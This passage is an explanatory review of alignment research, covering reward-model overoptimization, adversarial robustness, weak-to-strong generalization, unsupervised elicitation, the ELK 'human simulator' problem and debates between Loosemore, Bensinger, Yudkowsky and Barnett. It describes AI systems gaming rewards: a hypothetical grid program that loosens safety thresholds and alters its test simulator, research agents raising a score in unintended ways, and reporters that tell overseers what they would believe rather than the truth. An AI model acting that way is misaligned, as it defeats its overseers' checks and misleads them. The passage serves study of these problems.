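Those values are only for easy arithmetic. Best-of-n selection would need about 200 billion answers to reach d = 5, and Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000, a d of about 3.2. They had chosen the formula using results for only up to 1,000 answers, and it still predicted the results of the larger experiment well.

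Larger reward models did better, partly because they had smaller values of b. Halving b from 0.1 to 0.05 would double the peak to 5 and move it to d = 10. More comparisons also helped, once there were at least about 2,000. Using four times as many comparisons improved the true reward substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. At least in this experiment, Yudkowsky was right that extra computation on the same examples is no substitute for more examples.

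Chatbots with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same divergence, and the reward model overestimated them by almost the same amount, so the larger one did not seem to find the reward model's mistakes any sooner. It started with better answers and gained less from optimization. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, and they warned that the formula might break down for models that could deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not. In other tasks, Alexander Pan and colleagues found in 2022 that more capable agents exploited faulty rewards more effectively.

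The fall in true reward also shows that the reward models' errors were not just random noise. Suppose a score is the true quality plus an independent error, both follow a bell curve, and the error has a third of the variance of the quality. Then every extra point of score brings three quarters of a point of quality on average, however high the score, so average quality never falls as the score rises. Gao and colleagues suggest that true reward fell because reward models rely on patterns that fail outside their training examples. For instance, if longer answers were always better in training, a reward model may go on preferring them even when the extra length no longer helps.

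The experiment used another network's judgement as the true reward, so it leaves out any difference between how people label outputs and what they want. The paper cites an earlier case in which people's feedback taught a robotic hand only to appear to grasp a ball.

The same rise and fall occurs with newer training methods. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on rewards from rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a good answer, and tested them on medical questions from outside the training set. The true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the score used as the reward kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

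### Better judges and better teachers

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether reasoning makes a judge of story writing harder to fool. The judges were models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. They learned from the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter judge, which had learned from readers' votes on Reddit. Some judges reasoned in writing before choosing the better of two stories, and others answered directly. On a fixed set of human stories, the reasoning judges were more accurate at every size.

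The researchers then used the judges to train models to write stories. In seven of eight comparisons, the direct judges produced better writers at their peak, according to the 32-billion-parameter judge. One reasoning judge also produced a better writer when it was 79.2% accurate than after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3%. Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the model they were training. But greater accuracy on a fixed set of stories did not guarantee that a judge would produce a better writer, because the writer's stories keep changing during training.

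Unlike the 2022 experiment, this one gives some sign that larger models exploit a judge sooner. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter writer peaked around step 130 and then got worse. A 4-billion-parameter writer peaked around step 320, and two smaller ones peaked near the end of the run, at about step 460. Raychev and colleagues don't claim to know why. With a direct judge, larger writers continued to do better than smaller ones.

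Reasoning and direct judges are hard to compare cleanly because the two kinds learned by different methods, and because the 32-billion-parameter judge also answers directly and so may share the direct judges' biases. When a different large model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the direct judges' students in 42, which is too close to half to show which students were better. Students could also score high despite an obvious defect. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the direct judge's student at its peak opened with the same line.

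### How much the labels can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that the number of comparisons limits how much true reward anyone can gain from them. If K is the divergence and M the number of comparisons, the gain is at most

σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers' quality, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. More optimisation increases only K. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the number of comparisons limits the gain, and further optimisation risks making the answers worse. This limit rises slowly as comparisons are added. If half of all answers suit the prompt, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.7σ, and a million allow at most 5.3σ.

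This holds no matter how cleverly a learner uses the comparisons, so it is a precise version of Yudkowsky's claim. But the proof assumes that each answer's quality is independent of every other's, so the learner can't use a comparison between some answers to judge any others. It also assumes that the learner starts with no information about which answers are good, and that somebody chooses the comparisons in advance. A pretrained model already has a lot of information about which answers are good, and a learner that could choose its own comparisons might do better.

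Aouad and colleagues also tested pretrained reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people. The best true reward still grew roughly with the square root of ln M. Pretraining may have given these models a better start, but it didn't make additional comparisons much more useful.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach the more alarming conclusion that competence makes a machine dangerous when it pursues a fixed goal defined by outcomes. They imagine a program that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the program loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A program making random changes would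 probably never get one accepted.

One theorem gives the minimum information designers must put into a goal for it to be safe for a very capable machine to pursue. Designers can't know in advance which outcomes the machine will be able to reach, so they need to identify safe outcomes for many different circumstances. In a simple version of the theorem, suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, and the designers want a safe result 90% of the time. The goal then needs at least 5.5 million bits of information about what they want.

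That is less than a megabyte, so the theorem is alarming only if safe outcomes are much rarer than this or particular outcomes are much harder to reach. Marklund and colleagues think the real numbers are far more extreme. They suggest describing one outcome might take terabytes, and designers might need to describe millions or billions.

The theorem also assumes that the machine learns nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another. An extended version lets the machine generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. Real learners generalise much more widely. A model that knows a blackout is bad in one city doesn't need a separate label for another city. Marklund and colleagues argue that generalisation is unlikely to solve the problem, but they leave more realistic forms of generalisation to future work.

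They also prove that, under mild conditions, some goal containing even a little information about what people want will lead to better results than uninformed behaviour, if the machine optimises it weakly enough. How much capability is safe therefore depends on how much the designers have conveyed.

### Inputs designed to mislead

A reward model with fewer mistakes would leave a capable machine less to exploit. Researchers often look for a network's mistakes by giving it inputs designed to mislead it, which resemble the cases that an extensive search might find. If greater capability made networks harder to mislead with such inputs, reward models might stay accurate enough to judge more capable machines.

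For images, larger networks seem to do better. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested networks on altered and unusual pictures and found that, with each tenfold increase in parameters, they were fooled about 13 percentage points less often. Some small networks were fooled about 50% of the time, and the largest less than 15%. Most of the tests used general disturbances, however, rather than pictures tailored to one network's weaknesses.

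The results for language are less consistent. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that without explicit safety training, larger models were not reliably harder to mislead. When researchers trained models on misleading inputs, the larger ones learned more from each example, but the training took more computation. At every size tested, attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders did, though the trend suggested that defenders might eventually have the advantage as models grow.

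Larger reward models were not reliably harder to mislead. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared three versions of a reward model trained on 26 million comparisons, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter version was generally the hardest to mislead, and attacks that insert sentences into a text worked better on larger models.

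The kind of change also matters. *FLUKE* (2025) altered the wording of school mathematics problems and tested Llama 3.1 at three sizes. It scored how much each change disrupted a model, with lower scores being better. Spelling changes scored 10 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2 for both larger ones. Negation scored 22 for the 8-billion-parameter model, 17 for the 70-billion and 18 for the 405-billion. Extra size helped mostly with superficial changes, and much less with those that affected meaning.

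Larger models can also resist wrong labels. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) put labelled examples into the prompts of 21 language models and reversed some of the labels. Among the models that could do the task, larger ones generally tolerated more reversed labels. This helps when a label is a mistake. But a model that ignores wrong labels is probably relying on what it had already learned about the category, so it might also ignore correct labels from a teacher who meant something unusual.

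Longer reasoning usually helps a model resist misleading inputs. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer, without training them against adversarial attacks. In many cases the attacks' success rate fell towards zero, though there were important exceptions. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit in smaller open models. But when attackers could see the intermediate reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models easier to mislead.

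*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers a reason for some of this variation. It proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of a misleading input are closer to the model's training data, and reports tests that support this. A molecular smiley may therefore be one of the easier new cases for a language model, because it combines smiles, molecules and pictures, and people have written about all three. Extra reasoning would help less with a case whose parts were new, and a machine with its own technology could produce many such cases.

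## Using weak labels to pick out a concept the model already has

Teachers can label only so many cases, and they get some of them wrong. Both problems are smaller if the model has already learned the intended concept in pretraining, because the labels are then needed only to distinguish it from the model's other concepts. The learner that considered every "and" rule over an image needed about 1.44 million examples. The same formula gives 231 examples for a learner choosing among 1,024 concepts to meet the same standard, as long as the intended concept is one of them.

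The labels don't all have to be right, either. Suppose a teacher labels 60% of cases correctly, with mistakes at random, and each of the 1,023 rival concepts disagrees with the intended one on half of all cases. Out of 1,000 labels, about 600 will match the intended concept and about 500 will match any particular rival. The chance that some rival matches more labels than the intended concept is under 1%, so a student that picks the best match will almost certainly pick the intended concept and label every case correctly.

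But this works only if the mistakes are random. If the teacher makes the same mistake in every similar case, a student may be able to predict the mistakes too. The rule "whatever the teacher would say" then matches all 1,000 labels, 400 more than the intended concept does.

### A strong model with a weak teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested how far a capable model can surpass its teacher. They expected that people would one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. They studied a version of this problem with a small model in place of the people. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on these imperfect labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling for what the student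 might achieve.

Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

(student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher is 60% accurate, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the student has gained 12 of a possible 20 percentage points, so the PGR is 0.6. A student that only copied its teacher would score 0. Calculating a PGR requires correct labels, so researchers can't calculate one for questions that nobody can answer reliably.

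The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested them on 22 language tasks, chess puzzles, and predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer.

| Task | PGR from simple fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rose |
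| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the weakest teachers, above 0.4 for some small gaps in size | PGR fell |
| Predicting preferences | about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | PGR stayed low |

Students nearly always did better than their teachers, but larger students made better use of the same labels only on the language tasks. The preference result is the most discouraging of these, because "the answer people would prefer" is closer than a chess move to what Hibbard wanted a machine to learn. Burns and colleagues did not determine why the language tasks went so much better.

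One possible reason is that the students' pretraining data included similar questions with answers. To check whether the effect depended on this, the researchers trained simple classifiers on top of two image networks that had learned from unlabelled pictures. The labels came from AlexNet, an older network that was 56.6% accurate. The better student reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels, a PGR of about 0.42. So weak labels can bring out categories that a network has formed without seeing any labels.

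Burns and colleagues also found ways to improve the students, though none worked in every setting. On language tasks, they also rewarded the student during training for being confident in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the labels. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. In chess, it helped to have the small model teach a medium one, which then taught a larger one. Extra pretraining on ChatGPT conversations, without the ratings, raised the PGR for preferences by 0.1 to 0.2.

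Correct labels for easy cases did not always help with hard ones. Models fine-tuned on easy chess puzzles improved on average, but they did no better on hard puzzles than before, and sometimes did slightly worse.

A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), proves limits on how well a student trained on a weak teacher's labels can do. It attributes them mainly to the teacher's quality and the training objective, and warns against training the student on those labels for too long.

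By 2026, language models were searching for better methods themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* compares human researchers with language models on a chat dataset, where a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters taught one with 4 billion. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four published methods and reached a PGR (performance gap recovered) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

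The 0.97 is almost the whole gap, but it came from a search for a high score. The agents could submit their methods to a server that evaluated them, and Anthropic reported that they sometimes raised the score in ways it had neither intended nor anticipated. It also warned that this kind of research risks overfitting, where a method works only on the data used to develop it. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production. The result is therefore good evidence about one pair of small models and one dataset, but poor evidence that weak labels can now bring out everything a strong model has learned.

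### Labels from the model's own consistency

If the model already has the concept, teachers might not need to supply labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned pretrained models on labels the models generated themselves. The method searches for a set of labels that don't contradict each other and in which the model can predict each label from all the others.

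They illustrate it with four claims. The first is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the second is the reverse. The third is that cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and the fourth is the reverse. Exactly one claim in each pair must be true, so there are four ways to label them. Two of these are odd mixtures, such as labelling both honesty and cheating as the more harmless option, and a model could not easily predict one half of such a mixture from the other. The other two are the sensible labelling and its exact opposite. The model picks the sensible one because it has learned how people use the word "harmless".

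Thousands of examples can be labeled in too many ways to try them all, so the method starts with about eight random labels and then goes through the examples one at a time. It assigns each example the label to which the model gives the highest probability, given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that improve the overall score and sometimes accepts one that doesn't, but less often as the search goes on. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

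| Task | Accuracy without supplied labels | Accuracy with supplied labels | Where the supplied labels came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | answer key |
| Telling facts from common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | answer key |
| Guessing which of two bloggers is male | 79.7% | 80.5% | the bloggers |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 68.0% | 65.5% | one human rater per example |

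On the misconceptions, lacking the answer key made a model with 8 billion parameters do moderately worse but made little difference to one with 70 billion. A larger model therefore seems to need less help from its teachers, at least for concepts as common as truth.

Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it scored as well as a version trained with Anthropic's own human labels, doing better in chat and safety and worse in maths and programming. Another of Anthropic's reward models produced the scores, so the test shows that the two chatbots were about equally good by the company's existing standard.

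This method still needs teachers to name the concept. The model received a sentence such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B" and had to mark it true or false, so the wording identified the concept, as labels usually do.

Words can fail to pick out the right concept, and Wen and colleagues built a task to show this. They imagined somebody who loves poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". The model had to judge which poem was better, and the poem with "sun" counted as correct. The method did no better than guessing. A language model can certainly detect the word "sun", so it could represent the intended concept, but nothing in the question "which poem is better" would lead it to prefer that concept. Similarly, RoBERTa could detect grammatical features long before it preferred rules based on them. A few labelled poems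 might have been enough to teach the model this preference, but the method used none.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of such methods, arguing that the most consistent set of labels is also the one with the shortest description in the language supplied by the pretrained model. This is Solomonoff's preference for short programs, with pretraining replacing an arbitrary programming language. "Helpful" has a short description in that language because people use the concept constantly. "Contains the word 'sun'" has a short description too, but it isn't a short way to describe what makes a poem better.

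### When another concept stands out more

In ordinary use, the intended concept might also compete with another that is more prominent in the model. In 2022, Burns and others published a method that searches inside a model for a feature that, like truth, takes opposite values for a statement and its denial. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the method could find other features instead, such as whether a character in the prompt agreed with the statement.

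*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of methods. Some extracted answers from a model's internal activity, and one was similar to Wen's method but needed less computation. In the first test, Llama 3.1 8B had to tell right from wrong solutions to maths problems. Each problem had two solutions, and the researchers added a distracting feature to one of them at random.

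| Added feature | Usual change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A character agrees with the solution | a fall of more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra punctuation | within 5 points |
| Past or future tense | within 2 points |

The most harmful distraction was a person's opinion. In another test, the prompt specified whether the model should judge political statements by factual accuracy or by political leaning. Naming the intended concept was not enough, because even when the prompt specified accuracy, all but one kind of method gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better. The model was fairly small and had no training in following instructions, so a current chatbot might follow the prompt more reliably.

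Canavan and colleagues also tried sets of computer commands in which nearly all the examples were safe, as they would be in practice. The task was to rank safe commands above malicious ones, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. Learning from correct labels on a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, did work better with a larger model, scoring 0.87 with 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 with 8 billion.

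The methods also failed to distinguish questions that have answers from questions that have no agreed answer. When they were given a mixture of maths solutions and statements about what politicians ought to do, their answers were about as confident on the politics as on the maths. A method of this kind would probably also give a confident answer to whether Bob is truly happy on soma.

Canavan and colleagues found no method that was reliable on all these problems, and combining several methods helped only partly. They did not test methods that fine-tune the model, as the full version of Wen's method does. They worried most that teachers would not notice a failure, because people would use these methods where they have no correct labels to check against.

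### Predicting the labeller instead of the truth

The character who agrees with a wrong solution is a small example of a general problem. A model trained on people's answers might learn to report what people would believe instead of what is true. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains how a more capable model could be more likely to do this.

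In one thought experiment, a machine operates a vault that protects a diamond. One part of the machine, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible action. The machine's owners add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal workings to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to judge.

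The owners want a reporter that translates the predictor's estimate of the diamond's location into human terms. Christiano and colleagues call this the direct translator. The alternative is the human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and reports that.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | the diamond | "still there" | "still there" |
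| A clumsy thief takes it in full view | an empty stand | "gone" | "gone" |
| A skilled thief tampers with the camera first | the diamond | "gone" | "still there" |

The first two rows fit both reporters, so they can't show which one the model has learned. The third row could, but people watching the video would label it "still there". In the smiles case, the teachers had no example that could show which concept they meant, because nobody had made a molecular smiley. In the vault case, they might have such an example but label it wrongly, and the label would then count against the concept they intended. A learner that had to fit every label would then permanently reject the direct translator.

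Hibbard's last proposal, to reward a machine for agreeing with humans, comes close to training a human simulator. This may be harmless for ordinary smiles, since people largely decide what counts as a smile. But someone shown a convincing fake of a happy crowd would call the crowd happy. To give the intended answer, the machine has to predict what people would say if they knew what it knows.

More capability could favour the human simulator in two ways. First, the direct translator needs a description of how the predictor's concepts correspond to human ones, and this may get longer as the predictor gets bigger. To count the people in a room, it might have to translate from solid bodies if the predictor is simple, from molecules if it is better, and from atoms or fields if it is better still. The human simulator needs a description of how people think, which doesn't get longer as the predictor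 grows. At some point the human simulator could become the simpler of the two, and a learner that prefers simple rules would switch to it.

The other way is through better knowledge of people, since a language model pretrained on human writing has already learned a great deal about what they believe and say. The labels would then only have to pick out the human simulator, just as they might pick out the intended concept. Burns and colleagues expected this to make future models much better at imitating their labellers' mistakes.

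Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would always favour the direct translator. One idea was to penalise slow reporters. The predictor has already computed what happened to the diamond, so the direct translator can look this up, while the human simulator has to infer what a person would conclude. But if that inference is easy on the training cases, and the predictor is so large that looking things up takes longer, the penalty favours the human simulator instead.

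Another idea was to compare a reporter's answers across similar cases. A reporter that mentions tampering only when people could see it would look suspicious. But a reporter might learn to give whatever answers pass the comparison. The Alignment Research Center later ran a competition for new ideas, and its *ELK prize results* describes a similar weakness in a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video.

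Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected an idea once they could describe one plausible machine on which it would fail. They did not estimate how common such machines would be, so their counterexamples don't show how likely the ideas are to fail in practice. Christiano gave the problem perhaps a 50% chance of having a worst-case solution. The argument that translation gets harder depends on larger models using concepts further from human ones. If larger models instead converge on human categories, as they partly seem to, a larger predictor might be no harder to translate.

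### Whether students copy their teachers

The student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments copied some of their teachers' mistakes. A student often agreed with its teacher on more cases than the teacher got right. If a teacher is right on 60% of cases and the student agrees with it on 70%, the student must be repeating the teacher's mistakes on at least 10% of cases.

Longer training made this worse. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the training examples once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 0.05 for preferences and 0.15 for language tasks, but the researchers could find that moment only with correct labels. In these cases, more computation on the same labels moved the student away from the intended concept and towards the teacher's version of it.

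A larger student, however, copied fewer mistakes than a smaller one. This is evidence against the fear that more capable students are more likely to imitate their teachers' mistakes, but it may not apply to human teachers. The students were pretrained on an enormous amount of human writing but were not trained to predict a small language model's mistakes, so those mistakes may have been hard for them to learn.

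Burns and colleagues made the weak teacher's mistakes easy to learn. They added "I think this is correct. What do you think?" to each question, or the same text with "incorrect", depending on the teacher's answer. The student could then imitate the teacher by repeating what it had read. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 without the reward for confidence, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with it. This is an extreme case, because human labellers don't write their answers into the questions. But a model that could predict its labellers perfectly would have the same information.

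They got a similar result in a simpler experiment on science questions, where they could control how predictable the mistakes were. When the teacher used only features that the student also had, the student could reproduce every mistake and hardly improved on its teacher. When the researchers scattered the same number of mistakes at random, the student did much better than its labels. This is the same difference between random and predictable mistakes as in the calculation with 1,000 labels, so you can't tell from a teacher's accuracy alone how much a student can learn from it.

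Tests with human labels are harder to interpret. On Wen's blog task, people guessed the blogger's sex correctly only about 60% of the time, and a model prompted with human labels did much worse than one using its own labels. But those human labels were right in only 53.8% of the examples, so the model may have failed because they contained very little information, not because it had learned to imitate the labellers' judgment.

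A model keeps the intended concept even when it learns to copy its teacher. Burns and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the last layer of their models' internal activity. On a group of language tasks, these classifiers were 72% accurate on models that had only been pretrained, 78% on models fine-tuned on weak labels, and 82% on models fine-tuned on correct labels. Fine-tuning on weak labels had made the right answers easier to find inside the model, even though the model's own answers were less than 78% accurate. But the researchers needed correct labels to train the classifiers.

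## Knowing the intended concept without acting on it

Burns and colleagues found right answers inside models that gave wrong ones. A more capable machine might likewise know what its makers meant and still do something else. Many people find this hard to believe of a very intelligent machine, because people who discover they have misread their instructions usually change what they are doing.

### Loosemore's argument

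Richard Loosemore of Wells College turned this reaction into an argument in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). He considered a superintelligent machine programmed to maximise human happiness. In scenarios that MIRI and others had published, such a machine puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure, or rewires people so that they are happiest sitting in jars. He also discussed molecular smileys and sided with Hibbard on them.

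Loosemore thought that such a machine would contradict itself. It would know that its reasoning could go wrong, because abstract words have unclear boundaries, probabilities contain errors, and a search that stops early may reach a different conclusion from a longer one. If its programmers then told it that the drip conflicted with their intentions and that a design error must have led it there, it could carry on only by treating its own conclusion as infallible. Loosemore called this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility and argued that no coherent intelligence could follow it while knowing that its reasoning was fallible. He expected the machine to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take more context into account, which would make it safe.

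Loosemore blamed the scenarios on the assumption that the machine reasons with explicit statements, one of which is its goal. In that design, a single bad statement can ruin the whole system. He preferred systems that spread their knowledge and motives over many small parts, which settle together into a state that satisfies as many weak constraints as possible. He wrote that nobody had built a machine of the explicit kind with human-level abilities, while the world's roughly seven billion people were already systems of the second kind.

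Loosemore's argument works if the machine's goal is to do what its programmers intended. The machine then has a false belief about how to reach its goal, and the programmers' protest is evidence against that belief. But suppose its goal is to raise dopamine levels. It can believe everything the programmers tell it, including that they meant something else and built it badly, and still find no error in its plan. One critic made this point by comparing two goals, one that the makers intended and a rival that led to the same behaviour during development. A machine that had pursued the rival all along would be consistent when it later did something its makers hated.

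Loosemore's seven billion examples also count against his argument. People know that sex evolved because it leads to reproduction, and they use contraception anyway. MIRI drew this comparison in its technical agenda. People who learn how evolution shaped their desires don't conclude that they have been wrong about what to want.

### Checking with the programmers

Loosemore had a better argument about what he called checking code, a part of the program that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they meant. Yudkowsky had called such a check an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore asked why a machine that was supposed to consult its programmers before acting would rewire their brains first. In an earlier online debate, he had also argued that the check would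 be part of the machine's goal, so the machine would have no reason to look for a way round it.

He was right about a check of that kind. But "do only what the programmers freely approve beforehand" and "do whatever gets the programmers' approval" lead to the same behaviour until the machine can alter people's brains. A machine of any intelligence could have learned either rule. Loosemore's check is safe if engineers can convey the first rule, but they face the same difficulty with "freely approve" as the teachers did with "smile". One of his critics also pointed out that deciding whether a plan is inconsistent with a description takes human judgement. A strict check would stop the machine whenever it tried anything new, and a looser one would let some bad plans through.

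### Bensinger's answer

Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, had answered an earlier article by Loosemore in 2013 with the phrase "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He imagined someone who asks a superintelligence to fulfil their values and ends up in a heap of ashes. The wisher reasons that the machine must have been too stupid to understand the wish, too weak to grant it, or deliberately built to hate them. None of these seems possible, so the wisher concludes that the disaster can't have happened. The wisher has overlooked the possibility that the machine understood the wish perfectly but based its decisions on something else.

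Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would understand its makers' values better than they did. But its makers have to write its first version, which he called the seed, before that understanding exists, so they can't ask the superintelligence how to write it. They also can't just tell the seed to become friendly once it is clever enough to know what "friendly" means, because they would have to give it criteria for recognising friendliness. If those criteria were slightly wrong, the grown machine would follow them even though it knew its makers would regret them. Soares likewise warned in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, which might not be what its makers intended.

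Bensinger expected capable machines to arrive before anybody knew how to write a good seed. Far more people were working on capability, and intelligence is useful for almost any goal. Capability can also grow from a clumsy start, because a machine slightly better than people at improving machines can keep improving them. But he thought a half-good machine editing its own values was at least as likely to make them worse as better.

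His essay was right that a machine can understand a value without being directed by it, and nothing learned about language models changes that. It also claimed that engineers would have to settle a machine's goals before it understood human values. That claim has held up less well, because by 2023 engineers were still training machines that already understood a good deal about human values. Legg's argument faced the same problem of timing.

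### The dispute over GPT-4

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 had shown part of the problem to be easier than MIRI had said. Matthew Barnett did not claim that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, or that GPT-4 cared about human values. His claim concerned an ability that falls between understanding and caring:

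| Ability | What MIRI had expected, in Barnett's view | What GPT-4 showed, in Barnett's view |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding human values | a superintelligence would manage it | a good understanding |
| Judging outcomes in a form that engineers can use | hard to achieve | judgement close to an average person's, in text |
| Being directed by human values | hard to achieve | nothing either way |

A machine that understands human values might still be useless as a judge, because it might lie or say nothing. But GPT-4 usually gave sensible answers when people asked it whether an outcome was good, and engineers could in principle build those answers into another machine's goal. Soares had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a person would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk he had also described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a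 cauldron and it floods the room, and called it a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett didn't expect near-future models to fail dramatically at such tasks.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. The complexity of human wishes mattered to him because engineers would have to get all of it into a machine's preferences, which is much harder than getting it into the machine's predictions. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need bearings, but better ones shouldn't make anyone much more hopeful about building it. He admitted that he had not foreseen GPT-4 and so had not phrased his older explanations to prevent this misreading.

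Barnett answered that he hadn't made the claim Yudkowsky was replying to. Some of Yudkowsky's earlier statements support Barnett's reading. In *Magical Categories* he wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", by which he meant conveying the boundaries of categories like "good". In 2010 he praised someone else's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Bensinger later accepted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected machines to become so good at language before they could match people at science in general.

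Barnett guessed that MIRI had expected machines to understand language only when it was too late to use that understanding to shape their goals. If so, the expectation was wrong for language models, because engineers can fine-tune a model that already knows what people mean by "helpful". One of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that no current model fully grasps what people would want after long reflection, and that even a very clever person doesn't. This is a fair point about a machine that would run the world unsupervised, but a model needs much less understanding to follow instructions. Turner's later test with the molecular smiley is more evidence that models understand what people mean, but like Barnett's examples, it doesn't show what directs their behavior.

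Barnett's argument is useful to engineers only if they can make a machine's behaviour depend on GPT-4's judgement. One participant summarised Barnett as saying that we have found a very short specification of human values, which is code that asks GPT-4 what is good. A critic replied that code that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers is just as short. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger knows little about the decision and thinks more slowly than the machine, whereas a language model could be part of the machine and share its knowledge. Both sides have a point, but a machine that searches for whatever outcome GPT-4 rates highest would tend to pick outcomes that GPT-4 mistakenly rates too highly, just as chatbots learn to give answers that their reward models rate too highly.

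According to another reply to Barnett, a better model of the world does make human values easier to specify, but it makes every other goal easier to specify as well. Suppose the intended goal takes 510 bits to describe from scratch and a rival takes 500. In a machine that already has concepts close to both, they might take 20 bits and 10. The gap is still 10 bits, so a learner that prefers shorter descriptions favours the rival by 1,024 to 1, as before. Background knowledge improves the intended goal's odds only if it shortens that goal's description by more than it shortens the rival's. Pretraining on human text might do that for goals people often write about, though it would also shorten the description of "say what people want to hear".

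### Whether human text shapes motives

In 2025, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the effect of pretraining. To the question of whether learning from human writing makes a model more likely to care about what people care about, they answered, "Yes, but this doesn't help much." They compared this to asking a million monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet*, and correcting their typing errors. Success becomes astronomically more likely than if the monkeys were asked for all of Shakespeare, but they will still fail. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human concepts might become mixed up with whatever drives a model, but they doubt that the mixture would be good for a superintelligence to act on. They mention that current models seem to put effort into keeping psychotic people psychotic.

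The monkey analogy illustrates this view but doesn't support it. Monkeys type at random, so we can predict how often they will fail from how many of the possible pages are wrong. Training isn't random, and Belrose and Pope's addition experiment showed that counting possible outcomes can be a very poor way to predict what training produces. Yudkowsky and Soares may be right that the target is narrow, but they would need evidence about training to show that models end up far from it.

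Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, expects human text to help more. Early in its development, a model learns what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean, and he thinks this makes those concepts more likely to shape its motives. People had no concept of genetic fitness until recently, so evolution could only give them desires for things that tended to go with fitness, such as sex. If he is right, the comparison with contraception is weaker than it looks, because engineers can train a model that already has the concept they intend.

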